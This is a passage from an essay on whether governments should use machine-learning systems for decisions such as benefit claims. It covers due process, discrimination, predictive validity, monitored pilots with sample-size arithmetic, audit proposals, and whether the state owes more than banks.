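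Few claimants or their lawyers could do that. Coglianese and Lehr propose neutral statistical experts, or a full public examination of the model before the agency adopts it. They also suggest giving people time after the model's prediction to request a hearing before they lose any benefit. The agency would then learn how often hearings overturned the model, but it would also have to check a sample of unchallenged denials to estimate how many errors remained.

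### Discrimination and reasons

The constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids the government from discriminating on purpose, but unequal results alone do not violate it. Courts are most suspicious of rules that make a person's race an advantage or disadvantage in every case, such as a university's practice of adding twenty points to the score of every applicant from an underrepresented minority.

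Coglianese and Lehr argue that a machine-learning model would rarely treat people this way even if race were an input. In a complex model, the effect of one fact depends on all the others, so being female might raise one woman's score and lower another's. They add that if even the designers cannot tell what a variable did, a court will find it hard to conclude that the agency meant to harm anyone.

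That may well have been a sound prediction about litigation under the law of 2017, but it is an uncomfortable defence of opacity. The agency would win because nobody could find out what the model had done, which would not show that it had done nothing wrong. Coglianese and Lehr say that unequal effects on different groups may be the most acute policy concern they discuss, and they urge agencies to reduce such effects even where the law does not require it.

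Because courts usually defer to agencies on technical questions, Coglianese and Lehr think an agency could meet its duty to give reasons by disclosing the model's goal, optimisation method and input variables, and evidence that the model works. They consider "black box" a misleading name because analysts know exactly how such a model improves its predictions, although they cannot describe the result in ordinary causal terms. If a contractor's methods were a trade secret, the agency might be able to withhold them, and the public would then know why the agency acted but not fully how.

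Like Coglianese and Lehr, Lazar thinks that explaining the system as a whole will often be enough. He differs mainly in wanting to know who was responsible for each choice and whether a small change would have reversed the outcome. Under Coglianese and Lehr's approach, a claimant could find out why the agency uses the model without finding out why she lost.

Coglianese and Lehr recommend that an agency publish the models it tried and rejected, along with their predictions, to show that it chose carefully. Publication would also let outsiders detect predictive multiplicity, because they could see whether a refused claim would have been granted under another, equally accurate model. But Coglianese and Lehr mostly present this as good practice, not a legal duty, so an agency could often decline to publish embarrassing results.

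### Better than the officials it replaces

A system can be legal without being worth having. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, offer a practical test: the tool should do the job better than the people who do it now. It need not be perfect, since officials get tired, forget things, look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and decide similar cases differently.

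Coglianese and Lai cite research suggesting that algorithms could reduce the jailing of defendants before trial by up to 42 per cent with no increase in crime. Other research suggests that machine learning could help inspectors find up to 600 per cent more violators of water pollution rules. Both figures are estimates, not results from authorities that have changed their methods.

On this view, an agency should consider automation only if it comes reasonably close to meeting four conditions. It needs enough money and expertise, a goal that someone can state mathematically, and a large amount of relevant data. The data must also resemble the cases the system will decide, a condition called external validity.

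The agency then compares the tool with its existing process on accuracy, speed, cost, consistency, and effects on users and society. A mediocre chatbot may be better than waiting for hours on the phone. The Postal Service might accept a few more missorted letters in return for a large saving, but a regulator looking for dangers on oil rigs should not accept more errors to save money.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make a similar comparison about explanations. They suspect that critics hold machines to a standard no human could meet. Draft professional guidelines have called for access to the logic inside automated systems, but nobody asks for similar access to a judge's brain. When people explain a decision, even one that took months, they usually give a few sentences about the factor that mattered most. They may also be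 wrong about their own motives. A loan officer may decide within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, and then find a respectable reason.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they object to explanations that try to describe a system's internal workings, which they think are often no use to the person affected. They would prefer explanations like those people give each other, which cite aims and relevant considerations. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the demand for transparency partly to people's false belief that they understand how other humans decide.

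In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises in order to reject it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Someone could accept the first and deny the second, because there may be good reasons to require more transparency from machines.

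There are three reasons to inspect a program's workings more closely than an official's thinking. If a program fails because of a technical fault, a statement of its aims will not help an engineer find the fault. Inspecting a program also wrongs nobody, whereas an official has some claim to keep her thoughts private. Finally, a fault in a model can affect every case in the country, while an official's odd habits affect only her own cases.

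Coglianese and Lai see an advantage in scale, because correcting one shared system may be easier than retraining many officials. That is true once somebody has noticed a fault. Until then the agency repeats it in every case, which is a reason to test a shared system more rigorously than any individual official. These replies justify stricter standards for testing and access, but they do not show that government should reject a more accurate system merely because nobody can read it.

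### Whether anyone can measure the improvement

The argument depends on knowing that a system is more accurate. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt that developers can know this about one important group of systems, those used for "predictive optimization". They define the term as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then using the prediction to make a decision about that person. The definition excludes hand-coded benefit programs, such as the one that paid Danielle Johnson, and models that imitate past human judgements, such as essay graders.

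Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight that had serious consequences for people. The eight include the Allegheny child-welfare tool and COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The researchers checked each system for seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system.

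Several of the flaws concern measurement, because developers often cannot observe what they care about and predict something else instead. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record who was arrested, and police do not arrest people from all groups at the same rate for the same conduct. ImpactPro, a health-care system, was meant to find patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted their costs, which are lower for people who have trouble getting care. A test on past records would not reveal either problem, because those records also contain arrests and costs rather than crimes and medical needs.

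*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) treats this as a question of validity, the social science term for whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. The paper calls for developers to examine validity before deciding whether to build a tool.

A model can also be used on a population unlike the one in its data. The Public Safety Assessment, another tool for decisions before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the tool's thresholds led courts to detain too many people. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It advertised a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but a 2021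 study measured 0.63.

Coglianese and Lehr are inconsistent on this point. When they discuss due process, they say an agency can easily obtain representative error rates, as long as the test data resemble future cases. But in their discussion of discrimination, they say analysts cannot know how close that resemblance is, and give the example of the tax authority, whose data come from people it chose to audit rather than from taxpayers in general. They use this uncertainty to argue that an agency could not have foreseen unequal effects. If they are right, the agency could not be sure of its error rate either, and the second factor in *Mathews* would no longer clearly favour the model.

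An agency can reduce the uncertainty by trying the system on current cases and checking a random sample of the results. This works only where someone can later establish whether a result was correct, as they can with tax audits but not with bail.

### Whether anyone can state the goal

Someone also has to decide what counts as better. A developer can usually adjust a model to make fewer wrong denials if it accepts more wrong approvals, so the invented model above might have reached 600 wrong denials just by approving claims it should have refused. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge that setting the ratio between the two errors means putting a number on a moral judgement, and they ask who should have the power to set it.

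Fairness raises the same difficulty. Suppose people with a given risk score reoffend at the same rate in two groups, say 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues cite mathematical proofs that, if one group reoffends more often overall, such a score cannot also wrongly flag people who would not reoffend at the same rate in both groups. A legislature can tell officials to be fair without defining fairness, but a developer has to choose between these two kinds. Coglianese and Lai accept this and say that agencies need direction from statutes and the public about how to choose. They regard this need for precision as an advantage because it brings the choice into the open. However, it does so only if the agency publishes the choice in a form that people can understand.

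A well-specified prediction may still not identify who would benefit from help. Wang and colleagues describe a student whom a model correctly identifies as likely to leave college, but she is leaving because she plans to move to another city. Extra tutoring would be wasted on her but might keep a struggling classmate enrolled. Measuring the effect of help requires a different kind of study, which is slower and more expensive than training a model on existing records.

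### What an individual is owed

A change that improves decisions on average can still make some people worse off. In the invented example, suppose that only 400 of the model's 600 wrong denials are among the 900 that officials would have made. The model then correctly approves 500 people whom officials would have wrongly denied, but it wrongly denies 200 whom officials would have approved. Wrong denials fall by 300 overall, even though those 200 people lose something they were entitled to.

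An agency's defenders can reply that no procedure gets every case right, and that keeping the officials would sacrifice 500 people to protect 200. This is a good argument for adopting the model, but it does not show that the 200 are owed nothing more. The Court in *Mathews* remarked that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of a procedure's fairness. The 200 can reasonably demand a decent chance to show that the model was wrong about them, so the correction rate again matters as much as the error rate.

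Judging decisions by their accuracy also ignores the value of being able to plan. Wang and colleagues imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model predicting each teenager's risk of an accident. The state expects fewer accidents and more licensed teenagers. But parents can no longer tell when a child will be allowed to drive, so they cannot decide when to buy a car or whether to move somewhere with a long journey to school. An age limit of sixteen is crude and unfair to careful fifteen-year-olds, but everyone knows it in advance. An agency applying Coglianese and Lai's test could count this loss among the effects on users, but only if it thought to look for it.

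### Who should have to prove it

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers and agencies should have to justify each system before using it. They say that outside groups now have to prove repeatedly that such systems do harm. In the version published in 2024, they state their main claim differently, saying that the approach fails "on its own terms".

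The evidence in "Against Predictive Optimization" is too limited to support a general verdict. The paper's eight systems were chosen for their importance, not at random, and some of the evidence comes from similar systems or the authors' own reasoning. All seven findings about the life-insurance system rest on this weaker evidence. Coglianese and Lehr doubt that COMPAS, one of the best-documented cases, uses modern machine learning at all.

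Wang and colleagues compare systems with their developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A system could fall well short of those claims and still make better decisions than tired officials. Coglianese and Lai make this reply about external validity, arguing that human judgement also fails when circumstances change, so a model only has to handle the change better than people do.

The reply succeeds where an agency has made the comparison. Where it has not, the reply's success depends on who has the burden of proof, and the two sides disagree about that. Coglianese and Lehr reject any presumption against machine learning. Yet Coglianese and Lai expect an agency to show careful planning and testing before it lets a system decide important matters, which is much of what Wang and colleagues want. It seems fair to put the burden on the agency because, unlike a claimant, it has the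 records and can run the tests.

The agency should also compare more than two options. Wang and colleagues suggest simple formulas, broad categories and, for some scarce goods, a lottery among everyone who qualifies. They cite a study in which a formula using two facts about a defendant predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, which had 137 facts available. The credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models did only slightly better than simple ones and kept the simple ones because people could interpret them.

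Zerilli and colleagues observe that deep neural networks tend to outperform more readable methods, so the result will vary by task. If an agency has compared a black-box model only with its own officials, it cannot tell whether the improvement required opacity, because a formula short enough to fit on one page might have done as well.

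## The case for allowing it as a monitored experiment

An agency often cannot find out how well a system decides until it uses the system on current claims. Old files may not resemble new ones, and a test on paper cannot show how officials and claimants will respond. If an agency may use only systems it already understands, it will never get the evidence it needs to understand a new one. The more cautious case for AI in government is that an agency should therefore accept some unpredictability in order to learn, as long as it limits the system's use, measures the results and can undo them.

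*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) takes roughly this position. It warns equally against "passive waiting for certainty" and against letting procurement or political pressure set the pace, on the grounds that sound policy cannot depend on a single forecast of how the technology will develop by 2030.

### What waiting costs

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, thinks governments take a risk by not adopting AI, as well as by adopting it. In *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, it says that governments that delay miss out on savings and better services, and that they fall further behind companies in ability, which leaves them less able to regulate the technology. The OECD is worried about "analysis paralysis", in which fear of getting AI wrong stops even low-risk projects.

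This argument has some merit, because a claimant wrongly refused by an official after the agency postponed a better system has lost as much as one wrongly refused by a bad system. But delay does harm only if the new system is better, and the agency does not yet know whether it is. The OECD does not quantify the harm from delay in government, and it reports that the evidence linking AI to gains for whole organisations is weak. Its concern about delay is mainly for uses with high benefits and low risks, so it offers little support for a system that refuses disability claims.

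Mark Robbins, an Ottawa-based researcher and public servant, made a related argument in *The case against transparency in government AI* (2018), an opinion piece for the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*. He argued that if people could easily dispute every AI decision and probe the values behind it, the systems would become less effective and governments would stop adopting them. He also feared sabotage. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the messages people sent it on Twitter, and users taught it such offensive opinions that it was offline within 24 hours.

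Tay is a poor comparison for a model that an agency trains once on its own files, because strangers cannot rewrite those files. The point about the volume of challenges is stronger, since an agency that had to defend a model's whole design at every appeal would have time for little else. But agencies also discover mistakes through appeals, so restricting them would remove some of the evidence that is supposed to justify the experiment. Robbins would keep information accessible in principle to anyone with a "serious concern", but he does not say who decides which concerns are serious. An agency could let every claimant challenge the decision in her own case and leave most disputes about the design to auditors and test cases.

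### Three conditions

Láncos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, links the problem to a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, nobody can predict its effects well enough to regulate it sensibly. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Collingridge's advice was to make choices that are easy to correct and keep other options open. Later writers turned this into a list of desirable qualities, and Láncos uses three of them to assess automated decisions by European authorities.

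Inclusion, for her, mainly means that the data should represent the people whom the system will judge. She cites the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020, which marked down pupils from the most disadvantaged backgrounds too heavily. Collecting more data may help, but it also intrudes further on privacy. Openness requires an authority to disclose that it uses AI, what data the system relies on and how the system reaches decisions, because an official who does not know the logic of a decision cannot give reasons for it. Reversibility means that a person can get a flawed decision corrected. Hungary's automated speeding fines are a simple example. The notice must state that a machine made the decision, and the driver can ask the authority to consider the case in a full procedure.

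Láncos presents these as conditions for good administration in general and does not discuss pilots. Her idea of reversibility is also narrower than that of Collingridge, who wanted governments to be able to undo the choice of technology. An experiment needs both kinds of reversibility. An agency could correct every wrong decision and still be unable to give up the system because it had dismissed the officials who used to do the work. It could also switch the system off without correcting its past mistakes.

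Some harm cannot be reversed. In 2022 attackers obtained the data in KRÉTA, Hungary's school-management platform, including records of pupils' health and disabilities. The data protection authority learned of the leak about two months later from a news site, although the law required the platform's operator to report it. The authority fined the developer 110 million forints, but the fine did not make the records private again. The leak did not involve AI decisions, but any pilot that gathers similar records runs the same risk, even if it decides few claims.

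### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of something new. In finance, a company typically offers a product to a limited number of customers for a limited time, while the regulator watches and may relax some of its rules. Policy Options' *AI in government* (2018) proposed sandboxes for testing government algorithms, citing the Monetary Authority of Singapore's financial technology scheme as an example. It recommended that citizens as well as officials oversee the tests. Citizen oversight matters more in government than in finance, where the regulator and the company are separate. A benefits agency that tests its own system supervises itself unless outsiders can see the results and stop the trial.

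American federal policy allows something similar, which it calls a pilot. A 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, requires agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI, assess its effects and offer appeals. It exempts a pilot from these safeguards if the pilot is small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable, and people must be able to opt in or out "when possible".

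The exemption makes a pilot easier to start but does not ensure that anyone learns from it, because testing and monitoring are among the safeguards the exemption relaxes. If nobody measures the results, the agency has only adopted the system on a small scale.

### What a trial can save: an invented example

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and gets about 10 per cent of them wrong. A supplier offers a new system whose error rate is equally likely to be two percentage points lower or higher, and nobody can tell which without using it. The agency takes some of the claims and randomly assigns each one to either officials or the new system.

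The number of claims needed in each arm, n, depends on the two error rates, p₁ and p₂:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.84 assumes a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, both conventional choices. If officials' error rate is 10 per cent, the formula gives about 3,200 claims in each arm for a system error rate of 8 per cent and about 3,800 for 12 per cent. Roughly 3,500 in each arm is a reasonable compromise, and together the two arms would need less than four weeks' claims. A much smaller trial could easily miss the difference, and *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) warns that such trials may waste the effort of everyone who takes part.

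If the system's error rate is two percentage points higher than that of officials, it will make about 70 extra wrong decisions on its 3,500 claims. Introducing it everywhere without a trial would have led to 2,000 extra wrong decisions in a year.

| Choice | If the system is better | If the system is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the officials | No change | No change |
| Introduce it everywhere, untested | 2,000 fewer wrong decisions a year | 2,000 more wrong decisions a year |
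| Run a trial and adopt it only if it is clearly better | About 70 fewer during the trial, then usually 2,000 fewer a year | About 70 more during the trial, then no change |

An untested rollout is as likely to do worse than the officials as to do better, so on average it does no better than keeping them. A trial is better than either option because the agency can keep the system if it does better and drop it if it does worse. The system has a 50 per cent chance of being better, and if it is, the trial has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. On average, the trial leads to about 0.5 × 0.8 × 2,000 = 800 fewer wrong decisions a year.

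All of this assumes that somebody can recognise an error. An agency that only counted successful appeals could adopt the worse system. In the earlier invented example, appeals corrected 40 per cent of officials' errors and 10 per cent of the model's. At those rates, officials would lose 140 appeals in the trial, while a system with an error rate two percentage points higher would lose 42.

A better method is to have experienced officials decide the trial claims again without knowing which arm each came from. These reviewers will also make mistakes. If they misjudged 5 per cent of claims at random, the apparent gap would shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.8, and the trial would need about 5,800 claims in each arm. A larger trial does not help where nobody can establish the right answer, as with bail. Where the legal test is whether someone is of "good character", the trial measures little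 more than agreement with the reviewers.

The example also assumes that the system can be at most two points worse, which is optimistic for a system nobody can predict. It would be sensible to start with a smaller trial and expand it if the agency finds nothing alarming. About 200 claims in each arm are enough to detect a gap of ten points, which would mean about 20 extra errors. Smaller gaps take far more claims to detect, about 14,000 in each arm for a gap of one point.

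An average can hide serious harm to a minority. A group that makes up 5 per cent of claimants would have only 175 members in each arm, so the agency might not notice even if the system doubled their error rate. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* recommends that researchers decide before a trial how they will look for such differences. If the agency cares more about wrongful refusals than wrongful payments, it should also count the two separately.

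Many systems advise officials instead of deciding alone, which complicates the experiment's design. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise individual cases from trials that randomise groups of decision-makers. Seeing the system's advice on some claims may change how an official decides the others, which is a reason to randomise whole offices. But claims from the same office tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. If every office handled 100 trial claims and the correlation between errors in the same office were only 0.02, the agency would need about three times as many claims as it would if the errors were independent.

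Even a successful trial makes the system predictable only over a whole caseload, not for the individual claimant.

### Caputo's rules for a system that keeps changing

An agency that relies on a trial also assumes that the system will stay the same afterwards. Caputo proposes three changes to American administrative law that would help an agency monitor a system after adopting it. He expects AI to be most useful in routine decisions such as benefit claims, where an agency can estimate error and bias by sampling.

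Caputo would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the record that courts review. It would describe the system's role and how many of its outputs an official checks (all, some or none). It would cover the data, the results of testing for different groups, the weaknesses that deliberate attacks exposed, the plan for monitoring and every later change. It would also name the people responsible and list what the supplier refuses to disclose. A researcher running a trial would record much the same things. Caputo does not specifically require a comparison with the officials whom the system replaces, though OMB does ask for one with existing processes in its memorandum.

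The dossier would work with his "material-model-change trigger". An agency would check whether an update had changed the outcomes, the factors behind them, the effects on particular groups or the basic structure of the model. If the change was material, the agency would have to update the dossier, notify the public and explain what it expected to happen. If the update in effect amended a legal rule, the agency would have to follow the ordinary process for amending rules.

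If the agency looked only at totals, it could miss important changes. An update might leave the approval rate at 70 per cent in every group while moving thousands of people from approval to refusal and as many from refusal to approval. Caputo suggests running a fixed set of test cases through the old and new versions to see whether the model's internal activity has changed. Counting the changed decisions would be simpler. Under OMB's memorandum, the test is whether an update makes earlier evaluations misleading. That seems more useful for an experiment, since results from last month's model may not apply to this month's.

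Caputo's third proposal is "deference to audit". A court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if an independent body had verified that the agency met set standards for testing, monitoring and documentation. A claimant could still win by identifying a particular flaw, such as a bias the audit missed, but not by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. Caputo would divide the auditing among units inside agencies, outside government auditors and a central body for the systems that matter most. He admits that internal auditors may have the same blind spots as their colleagues and that the outside bodies need more technical staff. Until they have that staff, courts would risk deferring on the basis of little more than good paperwork.

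He states unusually clearly what would prove him wrong. The scheme depends on oversight costs growing more slowly than the systems' complexity. They could do so partly because one audit can cover many decisions. If audit costs rise in step with complexity, he writes, the dossier becomes another layer of procedure and the proposal fails.

His discussion of remedies contains a good argument for starting small. A court could cancel 3,500 decisions far more easily than millions. When a system with a fault has made millions of decisions, cancelling them all could overwhelm the agency and leave claimants without an answer, so the court may have to let the decisions stand while the agency repairs the system.

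### People who did not volunteer

Unlike patients asked to join a medical trial, the 3,500 claimants in the example could not refuse to take part, and they could not take their claims to another agency. They would bear the system's mistakes, while most of the benefit would go to people who claimed later.

Defenders of trials can reply that claimants do not choose their officials either, and that agencies routinely change forms, staff and procedures without asking anyone. An untested rollout also exposes far more people to the same risk, and the agency learns less because it has nothing to compare the results with. This is a good argument for a trial over a rollout, but it is less persuasive to a claimant who would have preferred no change.

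Letting her choose an official instead would partly make up for her inability to go elsewhere. But people with complicated cases may be the most likely to opt out, so a trial on the remaining claims could make the system look better than it is. Agencies also have a lot of room not to offer the choice, because OMB's wording is "when possible."

An agency can avoid much of the problem by first running the system silently. The system processes current claims, but officials decide all of them without seeing its output, and reviewers then compare that output with the officials' decisions. Nobody loses a benefit because of the system's mistakes. A silent run cannot show how officials would use the system's advice or how claimants would respond to its refusals, so it can replace only the early part of a trial.

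The agency can also correct the errors it finds. In the example, the reviewers would identify about 350 mistakes by officials and up to 420 by the system. If the agency corrected them all, people in the trial would end up with more accurate decisions than claimants outside it, whose files nobody had checked again. This answers the objection fairly well when the loss is a few weeks' money, but not when someone has lost her home or been deported in the meantime.

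The other main worry is that the experiment will never end. By the time the results arrive, the agency may have signed a long contract, moved its records into the supplier's format and lost its experienced staff. A minister who has already announced the savings will be reluctant to accept that the system is two points worse. The political climate may add to the pressure to continue. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, find that the United States, the European Union and China have all moved since 2024 towards favouring innovation over precaution. They also cite a British survey of 87 public bodies, in which 37 per cent had deployed AI and about 70 per cent were piloting or planning it, so many decisions about whether to continue are still ahead.

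These are reasons to expect pilots to last, but they do not establish how many do. The retired systems in the American inventory show that agencies sometimes stop using a system, although the count does not separate failed pilots from software that had become old.

The best reply is to decide how the trial will end before it begins. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* recommends preregistration, which means recording the size of a trial and the method of analysis in advance. An agency could also publish an end date and the error rate at which it would stop early. The system would then shut down on that date unless a named official published the results and signed a decision to continue. OMB and Caputo want contracts that make it easier to change suppliers. The agency would also have to keep enough trained officials to take the work back, and so pay for two ways of deciding claims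 at once. An agency that bought the system to save on staff will be tempted to skip this expense.

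## Whether government should be held to a stricter standard than companies

Banks, employers and phone companies use the same kinds of models as public agencies, and their decisions can be just as hard to foresee. Suppose that one model wrongly refuses a woman a disability benefit and another wrongly refuses her neighbour a loan. In each case, a different but equally accurate model would have approved the application. Many people would think that the woman refused the benefit has the stronger complaint, because government owes her more than a bank owes its customers. There are at least five possible reasons, but not all of them distinguish the two cases.

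### A refused benefit and a refused loan

Government can use force to jail, deport or tax people, while a bank ultimately depends on courts and officials to recover money from an unwilling borrower. This is a strong reason to hold government to a stricter standard in policing, tax and immigration. The reason is weaker when an agency refuses someone a benefit, because the refusal does not force her to do anything, and neither does a bank's refusal of a loan. Force matters again if the agency later decides that it overpaid a claimant and demands the money back, as Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly did to thousands of people.

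The neighbour can also try another bank, while the claimant has only one agency to apply to. Competition gives some protection against a bad lending model, because a rival can profit by lending to the good customers whom the first bank turned away. But a second application helps her only if the second bank assesses her independently. If both banks rely on the same credit score, she will probably get the same answer.

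A statute lists the conditions for a benefit, and the agency owes the money to any claimant who meets them. If a model refuses such a claimant, that decision is legally wrong. Nobody has a similar right to a loan, and a bank may turn down a safe borrower because it wants to issue fewer mortgages that year. When a bank refuses someone by mistake, it has usually just misjudged its own interests. Some public decisions are more like loans, such as discretionary grants, where the law lets officials refuse people who qualify.

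Consistency also matters more in government, though the argument for this is stronger in ethics than in British law. An agency applies one set of rules to everybody, so claimants with the same facts have reason to expect the same result. Customers do not expect two banks to make the same decision, and a bank may change its lending policy overnight. The law forbids banks to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex but does not generally require them to be consistent. A language model that gave identical applicants different answers would be a serious failure in a benefits office, but perhaps only a poor investment for a bank.

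Finally, a bank's power over a borrower comes mostly from a contract she chose to sign, whereas an agency has only the powers the law gives it. It therefore matters who made an agency's decision, for what purpose and on what evidence. Lazar's argument that the powerful must be able to explain how they decide starts from this kind of authority. Gregory Dawson, an accounting professor, makes a more practical point in W. P. Carey School of Business' *When the government uses AI*. He says a company can aim at profit, but an agency answers to people who want different things and expect to see its data and calculations. Moderna and Pfizer could develop their Covid-19 vaccines behind closed doors, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not work that way. His example also shows how the law can make up for private secrecy, because the companies had to satisfy the FDA before they could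 sell the vaccines.

The two women's cases differ most clearly in the legal entitlement and the source of the agency's authority. Neither case involves much force, and the neighbour's freedom to go elsewhere depends on how many lenders judge her independently.

### When an arbitrary refusal wrongs someone

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary refusal by a single lender or employer is not enough to wrong anyone, though the neighbour may still feel that the bank treated her badly. They reach this conclusion by examining what "arbitrary" could mean.

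"Arbitrary" might mean unpredictable. People have an interest in being able to plan, but Creel and Hellman doubt that they have a right to predictable decisions from a lender or employer, unless perhaps the company invited them to rely on something, such as a list of qualifications in a job advertisement. "Arbitrary" might also mean that nobody can understand the rule behind a decision. Explanations are useful because they help to expose prohibited factors such as race, tell applicants what to improve and let them correct false information, such as a bankruptcy that never happened. But a lender could serve all these purposes without owing anyone a rule that is easy to understand.

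Creel and Hellman think the most plausible meaning of "arbitrary" here is that the tool serves the lender's own aims badly. The neighbour's complaint would then be that the bank owes her a duty to be good at making money, which is a strange thing to owe someone else. They think a complaint that the tool fails to treat like cases alike fails for the same reason, since a tool that accepts one good borrower and rejects another is simply worse at finding good borrowers. Racial discrimination wrongs people because of the reason for the refusal, and it can be profitable, so it need not be arbitrary in this sense.

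The argument changes when many companies make the same mistake. Suppose that 100,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to three banks, and that each bank wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them. If the banks' mistakes are unrelated, about 100 people will be refused by all three, but if the banks use the same model, 10,000 will be. Each bank is equally accurate in both cases. Creel and Hellman say that losing so many important opportunities needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rational rule may not be justified if it excludes people from most of a market merely because this suits the companies.

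Breaking up a dominant supplier may not help, because companies that train separate models on the same data tend to repeat the same errors. Creel and Hellman would therefore add randomness. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all ten except Juan, and another finds all except Alice, so each classifies 999 people correctly. If every employer uses the first model, Juan will never get an interview. If each employer's software picks between the two models at random, both applicants have a chance, and the employers lose no accuracy.

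Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, doubt that this is always practical. HireVue, whose recruitment software has served more than a third of America's 100 largest companies, uses sophisticated models to assess written answers and video interviews, and training enough alternatives would be expensive. Models trained on the same data would also share anything arbitrary in that data. Ganesh and colleagues also argue that if a model's arbitrary decisions fall more heavily on a protected group, Canadian law could treat this as discrimination.

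### What changes when the state decides

Creel and Hellman say little about government. They limit their argument to fields where nothing fixes the criteria in advance, and they set aside criminal justice, where so much is at stake that people are owed accuracy. Their reasoning still suggests why a claimant who is wrongly refused even once has been wronged. The legislature has already fixed the criteria, and she meets them. The agency also can't sensibly answer that it has no duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, because its job is to carry out a purpose that the legislature chose. Creel and Hellman might say that she is wronged because the agency withholds what the law gives her, not because it acts arbitrarily, but she would have a valid complaint either way.

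American constitutional law already requires government to act rationally, a requirement it does not impose on private lenders. Creel and Hellman note that judges value this requirement partly because it can "smoke out" illegitimate purposes.

Scale also matters from the first day. A national agency with one model is in the same position as the three banks that share one, and the claimant has nowhere else to go. Picking a model at random for each claim would keep the agency from refusing the same people every time, but it is a poor remedy because two people with the same entitlement could get different answers. Someone who kept reapplying could eventually draw a favourable model, while someone who gave up after one refusal would get nothing. Random selection makes more sense for scarce goods such as social housing.

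### Companies as agents of the public

Other scholars reject the idea that ownership should decide how much a decision-maker has to disclose. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg (2026) begin with a familiar problem in economics, that an agent acting for someone else, the principal, often knows more than the principal and can pursue private interests unnoticed. They argue that the public is the principal of both government agencies and many private decision-makers, "to varying degrees".

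The claim is easy to accept for a government agency, which uses power delegated by the public, but more surprising for a bank, employer or landlord. Cofone and Strandburg argue that anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws give such companies public duties, and so make them the public's agents for certain purposes. They do not try to settle how far those duties should extend, which leaves a gap in the argument. If the law only forbids a bank to discriminate, the bank may be the public's agent in that respect without owing anyone an accurate decision.

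Agents can fail their principals by making too little effort or by preventing only the mistakes that might embarrass them. People notice when a court releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but hardly anyone notices when it jails one who would have done no harm. Cofone and Strandburg think such self-serving behaviour may be more likely in companies, because they have different incentives and fewer of the mechanisms that hold public bodies to account. If so, companies might need closer supervision than government, contrary to the usual ranking.

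Their proposal works in stages:

1. Everyone who uses such a system for important decisions publishes its error profile, meaning how often it wrongly refuses people and how often it wrongly accepts them, both overall and for each significant group. They also publish the results that each group receives.
2. If the figures look suspicious, the decision-maker has to justify them.
3. If the justification is inadequate, the decision-maker has to disclose more about the system, either to the public or, where publication would do real harm, to an oversight body.

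Large numbers of both kinds of error are a warning sign. So are differences in error rates between groups, which an average can hide. A system that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases overall could be wrong about 3 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of another, if the second group made up about 22 per cent of the cases. An imbalance between the two kinds of error may also need explaining. Wrongly denying food stamps to a hungry family almost certainly does more harm than wrongly giving them to a family that could manage without, so a food stamp system that mostly made the first mistake would look suspicious. A lender that refuses many people who would have repaid may have a good reason to be cautious, but Cofone and Strandburg think society might want it to take more risks with student loans.

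Cofone and Strandburg apply the same test to police software. One investigation found that 99.4 to 99.9 per cent of predictions by PredPol, a program for forecasting crime, were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. They suggest that police departments would complain if the program missed a crime, but not if it sent officers to the wrong place.

Decision-makers often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosing an error profile does neither, and that further disclosure is often safe too. A charity could openly say that it hires people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, because few people would do that much work just to fake commitment. Requiring only ten hours in total would be easy to exploit, but it would also be a bad way to find committed staff. The trade secrecy objection is strongest when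 a commercial system is very accurate, since a poor one probably contains little worth protecting.

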